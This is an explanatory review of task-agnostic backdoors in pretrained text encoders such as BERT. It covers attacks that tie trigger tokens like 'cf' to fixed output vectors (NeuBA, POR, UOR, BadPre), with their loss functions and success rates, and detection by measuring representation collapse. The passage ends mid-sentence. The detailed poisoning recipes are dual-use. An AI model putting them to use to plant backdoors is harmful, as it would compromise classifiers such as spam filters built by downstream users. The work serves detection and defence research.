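# Representation collapse as a sign of task-agnostic backdoors in pretrained text encoders

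## Pretrained encoders and backdoors that work on any task

A task-agnostic backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a pretrained text encoder before anyone has decided what to use the encoder for. A text encoder is a neural network, such as BERT or RoBERTa, that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers), which other models then use to filter spam, grade reviews or pick out names. Training an encoder from scratch is expensive, so most users download one from a public site and adapt it. A backdoored encoder behaves like a clean one on ordinary text. But when the text contains a secret word or phrase, called the trigger, the encoder outputs a vector that the attacker chose in advance, which changes the prediction of any classifier built on the encoder.

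Most known attacks of this kind train the encoder to give almost the same output vector for every text that contains the trigger, whatever else the text says. This representation collapse lets the attack work across tasks, and it may also make the attack detectable.

### What an encoder puts out

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) trained an encoder on unlabelled text by hiding words and making the network predict them from the words on both sides. A user could then adapt the encoder to a new task by adding a single output layer. A tokenizer first splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds the special tokens [CLS] at the front and [SEP] at the end. The network can use information from every position when it processes each token. Its last layer outputs one vector per token, with 768 numbers in the base-size models and 1,024 in the large ones.

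Users rarely need all of these vectors. To classify a whole text, they commonly use only the [CLS] vector. Named-entity recognition, which marks the words that name a person, a place or a company, uses the vector of every ordinary token. Some users instead treat classification as filling a gap. They append something like "This message is [MASK]" to the text, take the output at [MASK], and let certain predicted words stand for each label.

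Using the [CLS] vector as the summary is an imperfect convention. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), an overview of fast classifiers, reports that other tokens and the intermediate layers hold useful information that the [CLS] vector loses. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) tries to recover some of it by mixing in other layers and tokens. The choice of token also limits what "any task" can mean for a backdoor. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) claim that their backdoor carries over to any task that takes the attacked token's output as its input, which is a good deal less than every task. Some attacks target the [MASK] vector, so a defender who inspects only [CLS] could miss them.

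### Heads, fine-tuning and prompt-tuning

The layer that the user adds is the head, a small classifier that takes the encoder's vector and returns a label. For a spam filter on a base-size encoder, the head can be a linear layer with two classes, which has only 1,538 numbers to learn (two rows of 768 weights and two offsets). If $f$ is the encoder and $g$ the head, the label of a text $x$ is $g(f(x))$. Once the head is fixed, two texts with the same vector therefore get the same label, whatever they are about. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) bases its attack on this property.

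Users commonly fit an encoder and a head to a task in one of two ways. In fine-tuning, the head starts from random values, the encoder starts from the downloaded weights, and training on labelled examples changes both. In prompt-tuning, the user freezes the encoder and trains a small set of extra parameters around it. *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) studies two versions of prompt-tuning. P-tuning adds trainable vectors to the input, alongside the vectors of the real words, and trains about 0.01% as many parameters as fine-tuning does. P-tuning v2 adds trainable parameters in front of every attention layer and trains 0.1% to 3% as many. Prompt-tuning is attractive because it saves storage, since a company can serve a dozen tasks from one copy of a large encoder.

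It also means that one bad encoder can spoil a dozen tasks. And the two methods treat a backdoor differently. Fine-tuning alters the very weights that hold it, while prompt-tuning leaves them exactly as they came. (The outputs under P-tuning v2 can still drift a little, since the added parameters act inside the network, even though no original weight has moved.)

### A spam filter built on a downloaded encoder

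Suppose a mail provider downloads an encoder from Hugging Face, the largest public hub for such models, adds a head, and fine-tunes the pair on messages labeled "spam" or "not spam". The filter correctly blocks "You have won a prize, click here," but when a spammer sends "You have won a cf prize, click here," the message reaches the inbox. The trigger is the meaningless token "cf", which several of the attack experiments use. The backdoor is the learned link between that token and the wrong output.

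Attack success rate (ASR) measures how often inserting the trigger makes the classifier give the wrong label. If an attacker inserts "cf" into 1,000 spam messages and the filter lets 925 through, the ASR is 92.5%. Zhang and colleagues report this rate for a backdoored BERT fine-tuned on the Enron spam dataset. They report 99.2% for getting legitimate mail classified as spam, and 100% in both directions with RoBERTa. On clean mail, the backdoored BERT and an untampered BERT both scored 98.7 on macro F1, a measure that weighs both classes equally. A provider who tested the filter on held-out mail would therefore have seen no sign of the backdoor.

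Papers count ASR differently enough to matter. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard definition, in which the attacker fixes one trigger and one target label beforehand. Zhang and colleagues plant six triggers, fine-tune with five random seeds, and report the best rate for each label, so the 92.5% reflects the attacker's best combination of trigger and seed. Wei and colleagues insert each of six triggers in turn and count a success if any of them produces a wrong class.

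The last rule can give a high ASR even when each trigger works on only some inputs. Suppose half the messages in a test set are spam, and one trigger always yields "not spam". That trigger can fool the filter on at most half the messages, because the other half really are not spam. If a second trigger always yields "spam", the ASR under the rule of Wei and colleagues is 100%. This is a fair measure of the danger from an attacker who can choose among all the triggers, but it is less informative about how reliably any single trigger works.

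### What the attacker and the defender know

The attacker controls the encoder only until it is published. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who propose a defence against these backdoors called *Patronus*, assume that the attacker controls the training corpus, architecture and training settings but has no access to the user's data, fine-tuning settings or running system. Wei and colleagues also let the attacker send queries to the finished service, as anyone can by emailing a filtered address. The attack takes little compute because the attacker can add the backdoor to a good open encoder, rather than pretrain one from scratch, and upload the result under a new name. Wei and colleagues poisoned RoBERTa-base in less than 25 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and RoBERTa-large in less than 70.

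An attacker who does not know the task cannot tie the trigger "cf" to the label "not spam", as in an ordinary backdoor, because that label does not exist yet. The published attacks instead tie the trigger to a fixed output vector, called the target vector, and the head added later maps that vector to a label. The attacker cannot predict which label, because the head starts from random values. Zhang and colleagues found that the same trigger led to different labels when they fine-tuned with different seeds.

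So the attacker plants several triggers with target vectors far apart, waits for the service to appear, and tries them out. In Shen and colleagues' scenario, the attacker probes the mail provider's filter, finds a trigger that yields "not spam", and uses that one. Zhang and colleagues concede that their attack does not easily extend to tasks with more classes than triggers. Shen and colleagues carried out the publishing step by uploading a backdoored model to Hugging Face. They reported it, and the company confirmed that the threat was real.

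The defender in *Patronus* has the encoder's full weights and a small collection of clean text. Wei and colleagues used only 2,000 sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The sentences need no labels and don't have to relate to any later task. The defender doesn't know the triggers, the target vectors or the poisoned training data, or even whether there was an attack. The defender also can't count on having a clean copy of the encoder for comparison. Shen and colleagues suggest that an attacker might attract downloads by offering an encoder for a special field, such as biomedical text, or one with the newest architecture, and in that case a trusted copy of the same model may not exist.

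### Scanners that need a label

Backdoor scanners for text classifiers already exist, and the obvious move is to run one on the download. The common type looks for a change to the input that flips every text to one label. Yan and colleagues write the search as the minimisation, over candidate triggers $t$, of

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\; y \neq y^*}\big[\,\mathrm{CrossEntropy}\big(M(x \oplus t),\, y^*\big)\big].$$

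Here $M$ is the classifier, $x \oplus t$ is a text with the candidate trigger $t$ attached, $y$ is the text's true label, and $y^*$ is the label the scanner is currently testing. The cross-entropy is small when the classifier gives $y^*$ a high probability. The scanner takes texts from other classes, adjusts $t$ until the classifier labels as many of them as possible as $y^*$, and repeats the search for each label. If some short string makes the cross-entropy very low, the classifier probably has a backdoor.

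This works fairly well on finished classifiers. Yan and colleagues ran two such scanners, PICCOLO and DBS, on 140 sentiment classifiers from the TrojAI backdoor-detection competition, half of them backdoored. PICCOLO correctly identified 81% of the backdoored models and 96% of the clean ones, compared with 69% and 83% for DBS.

A bare encoder has no $y$ or $y^*$. It outputs 768 coordinates, none of which represents a class, so a defender has no candidate target labels to check and no misclassification to search for. The defender could train a head on film reviews, for example, and scan the resulting classifier. In principle this should help, since the head must give the same label to every input that collapses to the same vector. But it requires labelled data, and Wei and colleagues report that PICCOLO barely converges on task-agnostic backdoors even when it has a classifier.

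### A task-agnostic detector is something else

*Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces TABDet, a single detector meant to check finished models for sentence classification, question answering and named-entity recognition without a redesign for each. "Task-agnostic" here describes the detector, not the backdoor. TABDet inserts 62,599 phrases from the Google Books corpus, one at a time, into eight clean samples with known answers, once near the front and once near the end. For each phrase it records the model's logits, the scores the model assigns to the possible answers. A backdoored model gives the correct answer an abnormally low score when a phrase contains the trigger, and often when it contains only part of the trigger.

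The number of logits differs from task to task, so TABDet compresses the logits into a fixed-size summary that preserves the extreme values, and a small neural network classifies the summary. Lyu and colleagues trained that network on 210 models, 102 of them backdoored, and tested it on 210 others. Its AUC, the chance that a random backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, was 0.98 for sentence classification, 0.93 for question answering and 0.86 for named-entity recognition. The breadth of the phrase list matters a lot. The AUC over all tasks together fell from 0.94 to 0.81 when 24,267 two-word phrases replaced the longer list.

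These results are good, but they are for backdoors planted by attackers who knew the task and poisoned its labelled data, using attacks such as AddSent and BadNL. TABDet is called "task-agnostic" because the detector handles several tasks. It also needs logits and correct answers, so the mail provider could try it only after choosing the encoder, labelling the mail and training the head. By then the provider would have done most of the work using an encoder that may be backdoored, and it would have to repeat the check for every further classifier built on that encoder.

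Someone who has just downloaded an encoder has no logits and no correct answers to compare them with, but they can run any number of sentences through it, with and without an added word, and compare the resulting vectors. A trigger can control an unknown head only through these vectors, because they are the head's only input. This raises the question of whether a defender can detect the backdoor from the vectors alone.

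## How the attacks tie a trigger to one output vector

Like other neural-network training, the published attacks on encoders adjust the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the ones the trainer wants. In most of the attacks, the loss formula directly specifies the collapse, in which inputs containing the same trigger get nearly the same output vector.

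### The shared objective

Zhao and colleagues put the attacks into one formula. In slightly simpler notation, the attacker looks for encoder weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{x}\sum_{i} \mathcal{L}_E\big(f_\theta(x \oplus t_i),\, v_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{x} \mathcal{L}_U\big(f_\theta(x)\big).$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the encoder's output for the text $x$, $x \oplus t_i$ is the same text with the $i$-th trigger inserted, and $v_i$ is the target vector for that trigger. Wei and colleagues call $\mathcal{L}_E$ the effectiveness loss and $\mathcal{L}_U$ the utility loss.

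The effectiveness loss measures the distance between the output for a triggered text and the target vector. The NeuBA and POR attacks use the mean squared error, which averages the squared differences over all coordinates. The BToP attack uses the pairwise distance between the two vectors. Either way, the loss is zero only when the output equals the target.

The target $v_i$ has no $x$ in it, and this produces the collapse. Suppose training brings the outputs for two triggered texts $x$ and $x'$ to within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $v$. By the triangle inequality,

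$$\|f_\theta(x \oplus t) - f_\theta(x' \oplus t)\| \;\le\; \|f_\theta(x \oplus t) - v\| + \|v - f_\theta(x' \oplus t)\| \;\le\; 2\varepsilon.$$

So the better the attack works, the closer the triggered texts' outputs are to each other. The inequality applies only to texts whose outputs are close to $v$. Triggered texts outside the attacker's training set will have such outputs only if the encoder generalises well enough.

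The utility loss keeps the encoder usable. Without it, the encoder could most easily reduce the effectiveness loss by outputting $v$ for every text, and Shen and colleagues warn that clean texts would then map to $v$ too. With both losses, the encoder has to detect the trigger, output $v$ regardless of the rest of the text when the trigger is present, and otherwise encode the text as before.

The formula does not specify what counts as normal on clean text or which of the encoder's output vectors $f$ stands for. The attacks differ mostly in these two choices.

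### Keeping clean text normal

Zhang and colleagues' neuron-level backdoor attack (NeuBA) uses the ordinary pretraining loss as its utility loss, so the encoder keeps predicting hidden words in clean text while it learns the backdoor. This loss keeps the predictions good but allows the encoder's output vectors for clean text to change.

Shen and colleagues call their attack POR, for "predefined output representation", their term for the target vector. They make two copies of a clean encoder, freeze one as a reference and train the other. On clean text, the loss penalises any difference between the two copies' vectors at every token. On triggered text, it pulls the vector at the attacked position towards the target and still matches every other position to the reference. The collapse is therefore confined to the attacked position. If the attacker picks [CLS], the vectors of the ordinary words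 in a triggered text should stay close to those from a clean encoder.

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) prefer a clean reference model in *UOR* because the pretraining task varies between kinds of model. They list NeuBA as not applicable to XLNet and BART, whose pretraining tasks differ from BERT's. The attacker already has a reference model, because the attack starts from a clean encoder.

### Which output the attacks hold constant

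An attack on text classification targets the vector that the classification head takes as input. Zhang and colleagues refer only to the "output representation" passed to a linear classifier, which for BERT is by convention the [CLS] vector. Shen and colleagues specify [CLS], and they also attack encoders whose users average all the token outputs, by tying the trigger to that average. The average can be constant even if the individual token vectors vary, because different sets of vectors can have the same mean.

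BToP, the backdoor attack in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022), targets classifiers that fill in a [MASK] token in a prompt. It therefore has to tie the trigger to a fixed output vector at [MASK], regardless of the vector at [CLS].

In named-entity recognition, the head reads every token, so the version of POR for this task makes a trigger anywhere in the text send all the token vectors to the target. The outputs then collapse across texts and also across the words of a single text. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned such an encoder on CoNLL 2003, a standard set of news text with labelled names. With a trigger in the text, overall accuracy fell from 99.71% to 73.13%. Accuracy on the names alone fell from 98.47% to 0% with one trigger and to 0.05% with the other, mostly because the model labelled names as ordinary words. The head seems to answer "not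 a name" at every position, which is right wherever there is no name. This also means that both triggers produced the same label.

For named entity recognition, Du and colleagues instead fix only the vector of the trigger word itself, so that the model labels the trigger as, for example, a person. With six triggers, they got the model to predict three different entity classes.

| Attack | Output held constant for a given trigger | Choice of target vector |
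|---|---|---|
| NeuBA | the vector the classifier reads, by convention [CLS] | fixed in advance |
| POR, classification | [CLS], or the average over all tokens | fixed in advance |
| POR, named entities | every token | fixed in advance |
| BToP | [MASK] | fixed in advance |
| UOR, classification | [CLS] | found during training |
| UOR, named entities | the trigger word's own token | found during training |

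### Inside the encoder

An encoder looks up a fixed vector, or embedding, for each input token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. To find where POR stores the link between trigger and target vector, Shen and colleagues swapped the embeddings of a clean and a backdoored BERT and ran 200 clean and 200 triggered texts through each of the two resulting hybrids. The hybrid with clean embeddings and backdoored layers still produced the target vector when the trigger was present, while the other hybrid behaved like a clean encoder. So a defender would have learned very little from inspecting the embeddings of suspicious words.

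Each layer passes information between positions through attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on every other. In the clean BERT, [CLS] attended very little to the trigger "uw". In the backdoored one, it attended strongly to the trigger from the seventh layer to the twelfth, the last. BERT splits "uw" into two tokens, "u" and "##w", and [CLS] attended only to the "u". Yet inserting "u" alone had no effect, however many times it was repeated, because "u" has to pick up information from "##w" in the early layers. A trigger can therefore be a whole phrase whose parts don't activate the backdoor on their own, which makes it harder to find by trying single tokens. Attention was mapped for only a handful of example sentences, so the maps illustrate the mechanism more than they prove it.

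The rest of the text also affects the output, so a single trigger in a long text may not produce the constant output that the formula sets as the training target. Shen and colleagues counted how many insertions it took to flip the label in fine-tuned models, averaged over five triggers. One was enough on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with an average length of 23, while the Lingspam emails, with an average length of 884, took about six. Length does not fully explain the difference, since IMDB film reviews needed 1.5 insertions and Enron emails of similar length needed 5. In another experiment, they used the word "the" as a trigger and found that a few occurrences in a normal sentence did not activate the backdoor; only a larger number did.

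### Why the target vectors lie far apart

The attacker has to choose the targets without knowing which labels the later head will give them. For a linear head with two classes, the label depends on the sign of

$$u \cdot v + c,$$

where $u$ is the difference between the head's two rows of weights and $c$ the difference between its two offsets. A second target close to the first would very probably give the same sign, and so the same label.

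Shen and colleagues suggest using $-v$ as the second target. The second trigger's score is then $-(u \cdot v) + c$. Whenever $u \cdot v$ is larger in absolute value than $c$, the two scores have opposite signs, so the triggers give opposite labels. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about $u$, but has to hope that the offset $c$ is small.

With more than two classes there is no single opposite, so the attacker spreads the targets out and hopes that they fall into different regions. Shen and colleagues tried two layouts built from blocks of $+1$ and $-1$. POR-1 starts with a vector of all $-1$ and flips one more block for each further trigger, until the last vector is all $+1$. POR-2 takes every combination of signs, like the corners of a cube. A standard measure of the angle between vectors is cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and $-1$ for opposite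 directions. With the nine triggers that Shen and colleagues used for POR-1, neighbouring targets still have a similarity of 0.75. With the eight they used for POR-2, no two targets have a similarity above 0.33. (NeuBA's targets are at right angles to each other, according to Du and colleagues.)

POR-2, the better-spread layout, reached more labels than POR-1. Over ten repetitions, it covered an average of 95% of the labels in AG News, a set of news articles in four topics, while POR-1 covered 75%. On a YouTube dataset with nine classes, the figures were 68% and 46%. Roughly doubling the number of triggers raised them to 82% and 58%.

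Placing the targets far apart still does not guarantee that the triggers will control every label. Du and colleagues planted three triggers in BERT with POR-1, which for three triggers gives two exactly opposite targets and one in between. On five of six two-class tasks, the three triggers together controlled only one of the two labels. Either the offset was too large or fine-tuning had moved the outputs, but the results do not show which.

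### NeuBA's results on BERT

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model backdoored with six NeuBA triggers on SST-2. The attack success rate was 100.0% for making the model classify negative reviews as positive and 93.0% for the reverse. Accuracy on clean reviews was 93.2%, compared with 93.6% for an untampered BERT. On OLID, a dataset for detecting toxic posts, the attack success rates were 99.9% and 91.9%, and the score on clean posts was 80.7 with or without the backdoor.

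Like the rates for the spam filter, these are averages over five fine-tuning runs for the best trigger on each label. The 93.0% has a standard deviation of 13.7 points. Four nearly perfect runs and one at about 66% would give that mean and spread, so the attack probably worked almost completely in most runs and poorly in one. The 92.5% for Enron spam has a standard deviation of 14.5 points. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the trigger twice, the SST-2 rate rose to 96.5%.

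The label for each trigger changed with the random seed, but the success rate was close to 100% in most cases. The sign argument predicts this if the target vector stays roughly where the attacker put it and the head's boundary moves around it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even six triggers can all fall on one side of the boundary.

Other groups measured lower success rates for NeuBA. Shen and colleagues tested the backdoored BERT that Zhang and colleagues had uploaded to Hugging Face. One trigger, the symbol "≡", had a success rate of 98.7%, but the other five ranged from 6.5% to 29.8%. Part of the gap from the original results arises because Zhang and colleagues counted only the best trigger for each label, which gives a higher figure than an average over all triggers. But Du and colleagues also counted only the best trigger for each label, and the NeuBA model they trained scored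 7.0% on SST-2, where a clean BERT scored 4.9%. Both groups were presenting rival attacks and may have put less effort into making NeuBA work. Still, the near-perfect figures probably show what NeuBA can do in good conditions, and a defender who tests a detector on NeuBA models should first check that their backdoors work.

### UOR lets training choose the targets

Du and colleagues argue that hand-picked targets leave parts of the output space uncovered, and that a layout which suits one encoder may not suit another. Their attack, UOR ("uniform and universal output representations"), sets no target vectors at all. It sorts the texts into groups, one for the clean texts and one for each trigger, and minimises a contrastive loss:

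$$\mathcal{L}_p = -\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\;\mathbb{E}_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p / \tau)}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a / \tau)}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the output for text $i$, $P(i)$ contains the texts in the same group, $A(i)$ contains all texts except $i$, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes similar outputs from dissimilar ones. The fraction is large when $z_i$ is similar to the outputs of its own group and to few others. Minimising the loss therefore pulls the outputs of texts with the same trigger together and pushes those of different triggers apart. NeuBA and POR produce the collapse indirectly, by drawing every triggered text to one point, whereas UOR directly trains the outputs for each trigger to be similar and leaves their location open, as long as it is away from the other groups.

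The clean texts are also a group, so this loss alone would pull their outputs together. A second term counteracts this by penalising differences between the encoder's outputs for clean texts and those of a clean reference encoder.

A plot of 1,000 outputs from a BERT with three UOR triggers shows a separate, tight cluster for each trigger. The clusters remained after fine-tuning on SST-2 and covered the regions of both labels. Earlier attacks determine which label a trigger yields by feeding the trigger alone to the classifier. Du and colleagues noticed that the resulting output sometimes fell in a different label's region from the output for a normal text with the trigger inserted. The two would agree if the encoder ignored everything except the trigger. Du and colleagues now insert the trigger into real texts and take the most frequent label.

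The learned targets reached more labels than the fixed ones. On the six two-class tasks, with three triggers each, POR-1 reached only one label on five tasks, POR-2 on three and UOR on one. A variant called UOR-G, which also searches for suitable trigger words, reached both labels on all six. The gap was largest on Yahoo Answers, which has ten topics and was attacked with 15 triggers. The success rate there, averaged over all labels and counting a label that no trigger reaches as zero, was 24% for POR-2, 43% for UOR and 76% for UOR-G. UOR-G still missed a good part of the label space, and it did worse than plain UOR in some prompt-tuning settings. Du and colleagues attribute this to the attacker not knowing how later tuning will rearrange the outputs.

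The BadCSE attack aligns triggered texts with sentences selected beforehand, so its target is the vector of a real sentence. The choice of sentence limits how well the attack works.

### BadPre sets no target vector

*BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) instead corrupts the hidden-word task of ordinary pretraining. It inserts a trigger into some of the sentences and replaces the correct answer with a random word from the training data. The encoder then trains on the clean and poisoned sentences together, with the usual word-prediction loss. This loss contains no $v$ and no term that compares one triggered text with another.

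The predictions should collapse all the same. Let $c$ be a triggered sentence with its hidden word, $q(w)$ the probability that the random answer is the word $w$, and $p(w \mid c)$ the probability that the model gives to $w$. The expected cross-entropy loss on this sentence is

$$-\sum_w q(w) \log p(w \mid c) \;=\; H(q) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid c)\big).$$

The entropy $H(q)$ does not depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the prediction $p(\cdot \mid c)$ is from $q$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. So the best prediction for any triggered sentence is $q$, the general distribution of random answers. Because $q$ does not depend on $c$, the model can do no better than ignore the sentence.

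Chen and colleagues, however, describe replacing the answer with "another" random word, which would rule out the original one. The best prediction then assigns slightly less probability to whatever word best fits the sentence, so it varies with the text, though for most words the difference is tiny.

The distribution $q$ is also the same for every trigger, so BadPre's triggers should all have the same effect. An attacker can't use one to get "spam" and another to get "not spam". Du and colleagues accordingly describe BadPre as a way to disrupt a model rather than to steer it to a label, and Chen and colleagues measure its success by how much performance drops.

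The argument so far concerns predicted words, and extending it to the encoder's vectors takes further assumptions. Even at the hidden position, equal predictions do not strictly imply equal vectors, because the part of the model that turns vectors into word probabilities may discard some differences. The word-prediction loss also does not directly constrain the vector at [CLS], because no word is hidden there. An encoder that detects the trigger could remove the text's content at every position, which would make [CLS] collapse too, or it could stop only the hidden positions from using their context, which would leave [CLS] as informative as before.

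The results on later tasks are evidence against the harmless version. With a trigger in the text, accuracy on SST-2 fell from 92.2% to 51.3%, about what guessing would give. On MRPC, which tests paraphrase recognition, the F1 score fell from 87.3 to exactly 0, so the model identified no paraphrases correctly. On CoLA, which tests grammatical judgement, the correlation with the right answers also fell to exactly 0. A collapsed [CLS] vector would make the classifier give every triggered text the same label, which would produce both zeros.

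But another result in the same experiment does not fit a complete collapse. In STS-B, the model scores how similar two sentences are. With the trigger in the first sentence, the correlation between the model's scores and the correct ones fell from 0.88 to 0.60. If the output vector were constant, every pair would get the same score, and the scores could not correlate with the correct ones at all. So some information about the text still got through. It is hard to tell how much, because correlation does not depend on scale, and tiny differences between nearly identical vectors could be enough to produce this result. All of these models had also been fine-tuned, which may have restored some of what the backdoor had removed.

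Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the correct answer with its antonym instead of a random word. Unlike the random-word version, this backdoor had almost no effect on later tasks, and SST-2 accuracy with the trigger present was 92.3%. They suggest that the training changes little because antonyms fit into the same contexts as the original words. A related explanation, based on the loss, is that random words give the encoder a reason to ignore the text. To predict an antonym, the encoder still has to read the sentence, so nothing pushes different triggered texts towards the same output.

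This makes a collapse of [CLS] in BadPre plausible, but it is still an inference. Chen and colleagues report only task scores and did not compare the [CLS] vectors of different triggered texts. The comparison would require only the backdoored encoder, one of its triggers and a few hundred ordinary sentences.

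## What collapse is and how to measure it

Two numbers describe collapse in any encoder, and measuring them would also settle the question that Chen and colleagues left open about BadPre. Shift similarity (S1) is the mean cosine similarity between a text's output with the trigger and its output without it, so a low S1 means that the trigger moves outputs far. Same-trigger similarity (S2) is the mean cosine similarity between the outputs of different texts that all contain the trigger, so a high S2 means that these outputs lie close together. A trigger collapses an encoder's outputs when S1 is low and S2 is high. Zhao and colleagues use these two conditions to confirm a suspected trigger.

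### The two averages

Take $n$ ordinary texts. Let $a_i$ be the encoder's output for text $i$, and $b_i$ its output for the same text with the candidate trigger inserted, each divided by its own length. The cosine similarity of two vectors of length 1 is their dot product, so

$$S_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} a_i \cdot b_i, \qquad S_2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} b_i \cdot b_j.$$

A set of 1,000 texts has 499,500 pairs, but nobody has to go through them all, because S2 depends only on the mean vector $m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i b_i$. Multiplying out $n^2|m|^2$ gives the dot product of every $b_i$ with every $b_j$. The $n$ products of a vector with itself each equal 1, and the remaining $n(n-1)$ products average S2. So $n^2|m|^2 = n + n(n-1)S_2$, and therefore

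$$S_2 = \frac{n|m|^2 - 1}{n-1}.$$

For a small example, imagine an encoder with only two output coordinates and three texts, whose clean outputs are $(1, 0)$, $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. With the trigger inserted, the outputs become $(-0.6, 0.8)$, $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$. The dot products of each text's two outputs are $-0.6$, $0$ and $0$, so S1 is $-0.2$. The triggered outputs have the mean $m = (-0.667, 0.733)$, with $|m|^2 = 0.982$, and the formula gives

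$$S_2 = \frac{3 \times 0.982 - 1}{2} = 0.973.$$

Averaging the similarities of the three pairs (1, 0.96 and 0.96) gives the same answer. The same calculation on the clean outputs gives 0.787, the mean similarity between different clean texts. An S2 value is hard to interpret without this baseline.

The gap between S2 and 1 also has a direct meaning. Rearranging the formula gives

$$1 - S_2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i |b_i - m|^2,$$

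which is the sample variance of the scaled outputs, added up over all coordinates. In the example it falls from 0.213 for the clean texts to 0.027 for the triggered ones, so the trigger has removed seven eighths of the variance. This ratio is often easier to interpret than S2 itself. An increase in S2 from 0.98 to 0.99 looks tiny, but it halves the remaining variance.

### Four combinations of high and low

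An ordinary word gives a high S1 and a moderate S2, because inserting it barely changes a text's output and leaves the outputs of different texts as different as before. When Zhao and colleagues ran their trigger search on a clean BERT, the eight tokens it returned had an S1 between 0.88 and 0.95 and an S2 between 0.67 and 0.74. The token "smashwords", for example, had an S1 of 0.881 and an S2 of 0.737. The search picks words that behave like triggers, so a random word would probably change the outputs even less.

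A working trigger gives a low S1 and a high S2. Zhao and colleagues planted six triggers in BERT with POR-1. The trigger "ak" had an S1 of $-0.004$ and an S2 of 0.9999, and the weakest trigger, "xx", had an S1 of 0.174 and an S2 of 0.9992. In the same encoder, the harmless word "housemates" had an S1 of 0.932 and an S2 of 0.722, much like a word in clean BERT. So collapse is specific to a particular insertion, and the encoder can look normal for every other word.

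When S1 and S2 are both low, the insertion moves the outputs a long way but scatters them. Wei and colleagues found this while searching for backdoors with artificial input vectors, which need not correspond to any real word. Even in clean models, some of these vectors pushed the outputs far from the clean ones without making them more alike. A defender who looked only at S1 would wrongly flag clean encoders as backdoored. Such an insertion is also a poor universal trigger, since the scattered outputs can land on either side of a later head's decision boundary.

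Both numbers can also be high, but only if the encoder already gives similar outputs to all texts. In an encoder with a baseline of 0.95, an S2 of 0.95 is normal for any word, so a defender who looked only at S2 would mistake ordinary words for triggers. To see why a high baseline is necessary, suppose that every text's output with the insertion has a similarity of 0.95 to its output without it, an angle of about 18 degrees, and that any two outputs with the insertion have a similarity of 0.99, an angle of about 8 degrees. The angle between any two clean outputs is then at most about $18 + 8 + 18 = 44$ degrees, so their similarity is at least about 0.7.

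The definition also applies only if the trigger is short compared with the text. If someone appends the same 200-word paragraph to several three-word messages, the resulting texts are nearly identical, and a clean encoder should give them similar outputs that are far from the original ones. S1 would then be low and S2 high even without a backdoor. A defender can avoid this false alarm by testing short insertions in full sentences and comparing them with other strings of the same length.

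### Zhao and colleagues' measurements on BERT

Zhao and colleagues measured both similarities, and the baseline, on a clean and a backdoored BERT:

| Mean cosine similarity | Clean encoder | Backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Between different clean texts (baseline) | 0.6383 | 0.6876 |
| Between different triggered texts (S2) | 0.6517 | 0.9908 |
| Between a clean text and its triggered version (S1) | 0.9714 | 0.0844 |

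In the backdoored encoder, $1 - S_2$ is 0.3124 for clean texts and 0.0092 for triggered ones, so inserting the trigger reduces the variance by a factor of about 34. In the clean encoder, inserting the same trigger reduces the variance by only 4%, roughly what one would expect from adding the same odd word to every text.

In the backdoored encoder, a text and its own triggered version have a similarity (S1) of 0.08, compared with a baseline of 0.69 for two unrelated clean texts. Inserting the trigger therefore changes the output much more than replacing the whole text with another, and moves it to a region that clean texts do not normally reach.

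S1 pairs each text with its own triggered version. Zhao and colleagues do not say so explicitly, but the clean encoder's result of 0.9714 shows it, because random pairing would have given a result close to 0.64.

Averages can hide a trigger that works on most texts and fails on some, as POR does on long emails when the trigger appears only once. Suppose a trigger sends 90% of texts to exactly the same point and leaves the other 10% where they were. With the similarities of the backdoored BERT, S2 would be about

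$$0.9^2 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.08 + 0.1^2 \times 0.69 = 0.83.$$

This trigger would control the label of nine texts in ten, even though an S2 of 0.83 does not look like a collapse. The median similarity over all pairs would be 1, because 81% of the pairs consist of two collapsed texts, so it helps to look at the spread of the similarities as well as their mean. The same arithmetic may explain why the 0.9908 in the table is lower than the values for the six individual triggers, which are all at least 0.9992. A trigger that failed on one text in 200 would lower S2 from 1 to 0.991. But Zhao and colleagues do not name the attack used for the table, so the difference could also come from the attack.

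*Patronus* uses the symbol "dis" inconsistently. Zhao and colleagues define it as a distance between output vectors and use it to state their findings as two inequalities. Under that definition, the first inequality means that clean and triggered texts are much closer together in the backdoored encoder than in the clean one, which is the opposite of what they found. The second means that triggered texts are further apart than clean ones. Both inequalities match the measurements only if "dis" is a similarity. In the loss function for their trigger search, however, "dis" must be a distance, because the search minimises it for texts with the same trigger. The table and the definitions of S1 and S2 are unambiguous, so they are a better starting point for reproducing the work.

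### LMSanitator's two observations

Wei and colleagues had described the same two properties earlier, as the basis of *LMSanitator*. They planted POR triggers in BERT and took one film-review sentence from SST-2. They inserted each trigger into it, and also 200 random words that were not triggers, and plotted the resulting [CLS] vectors. The sentence with a trigger lay far away from all the versions with ordinary words. In symbols, for a trigger $t$ and ordinary words $w_i$ and $w_j$,

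$$\mathrm{dis}(x \oplus w_i,\, x \oplus t) \gg \mathrm{dis}(x \oplus w_i,\, x \oplus w_j),$$

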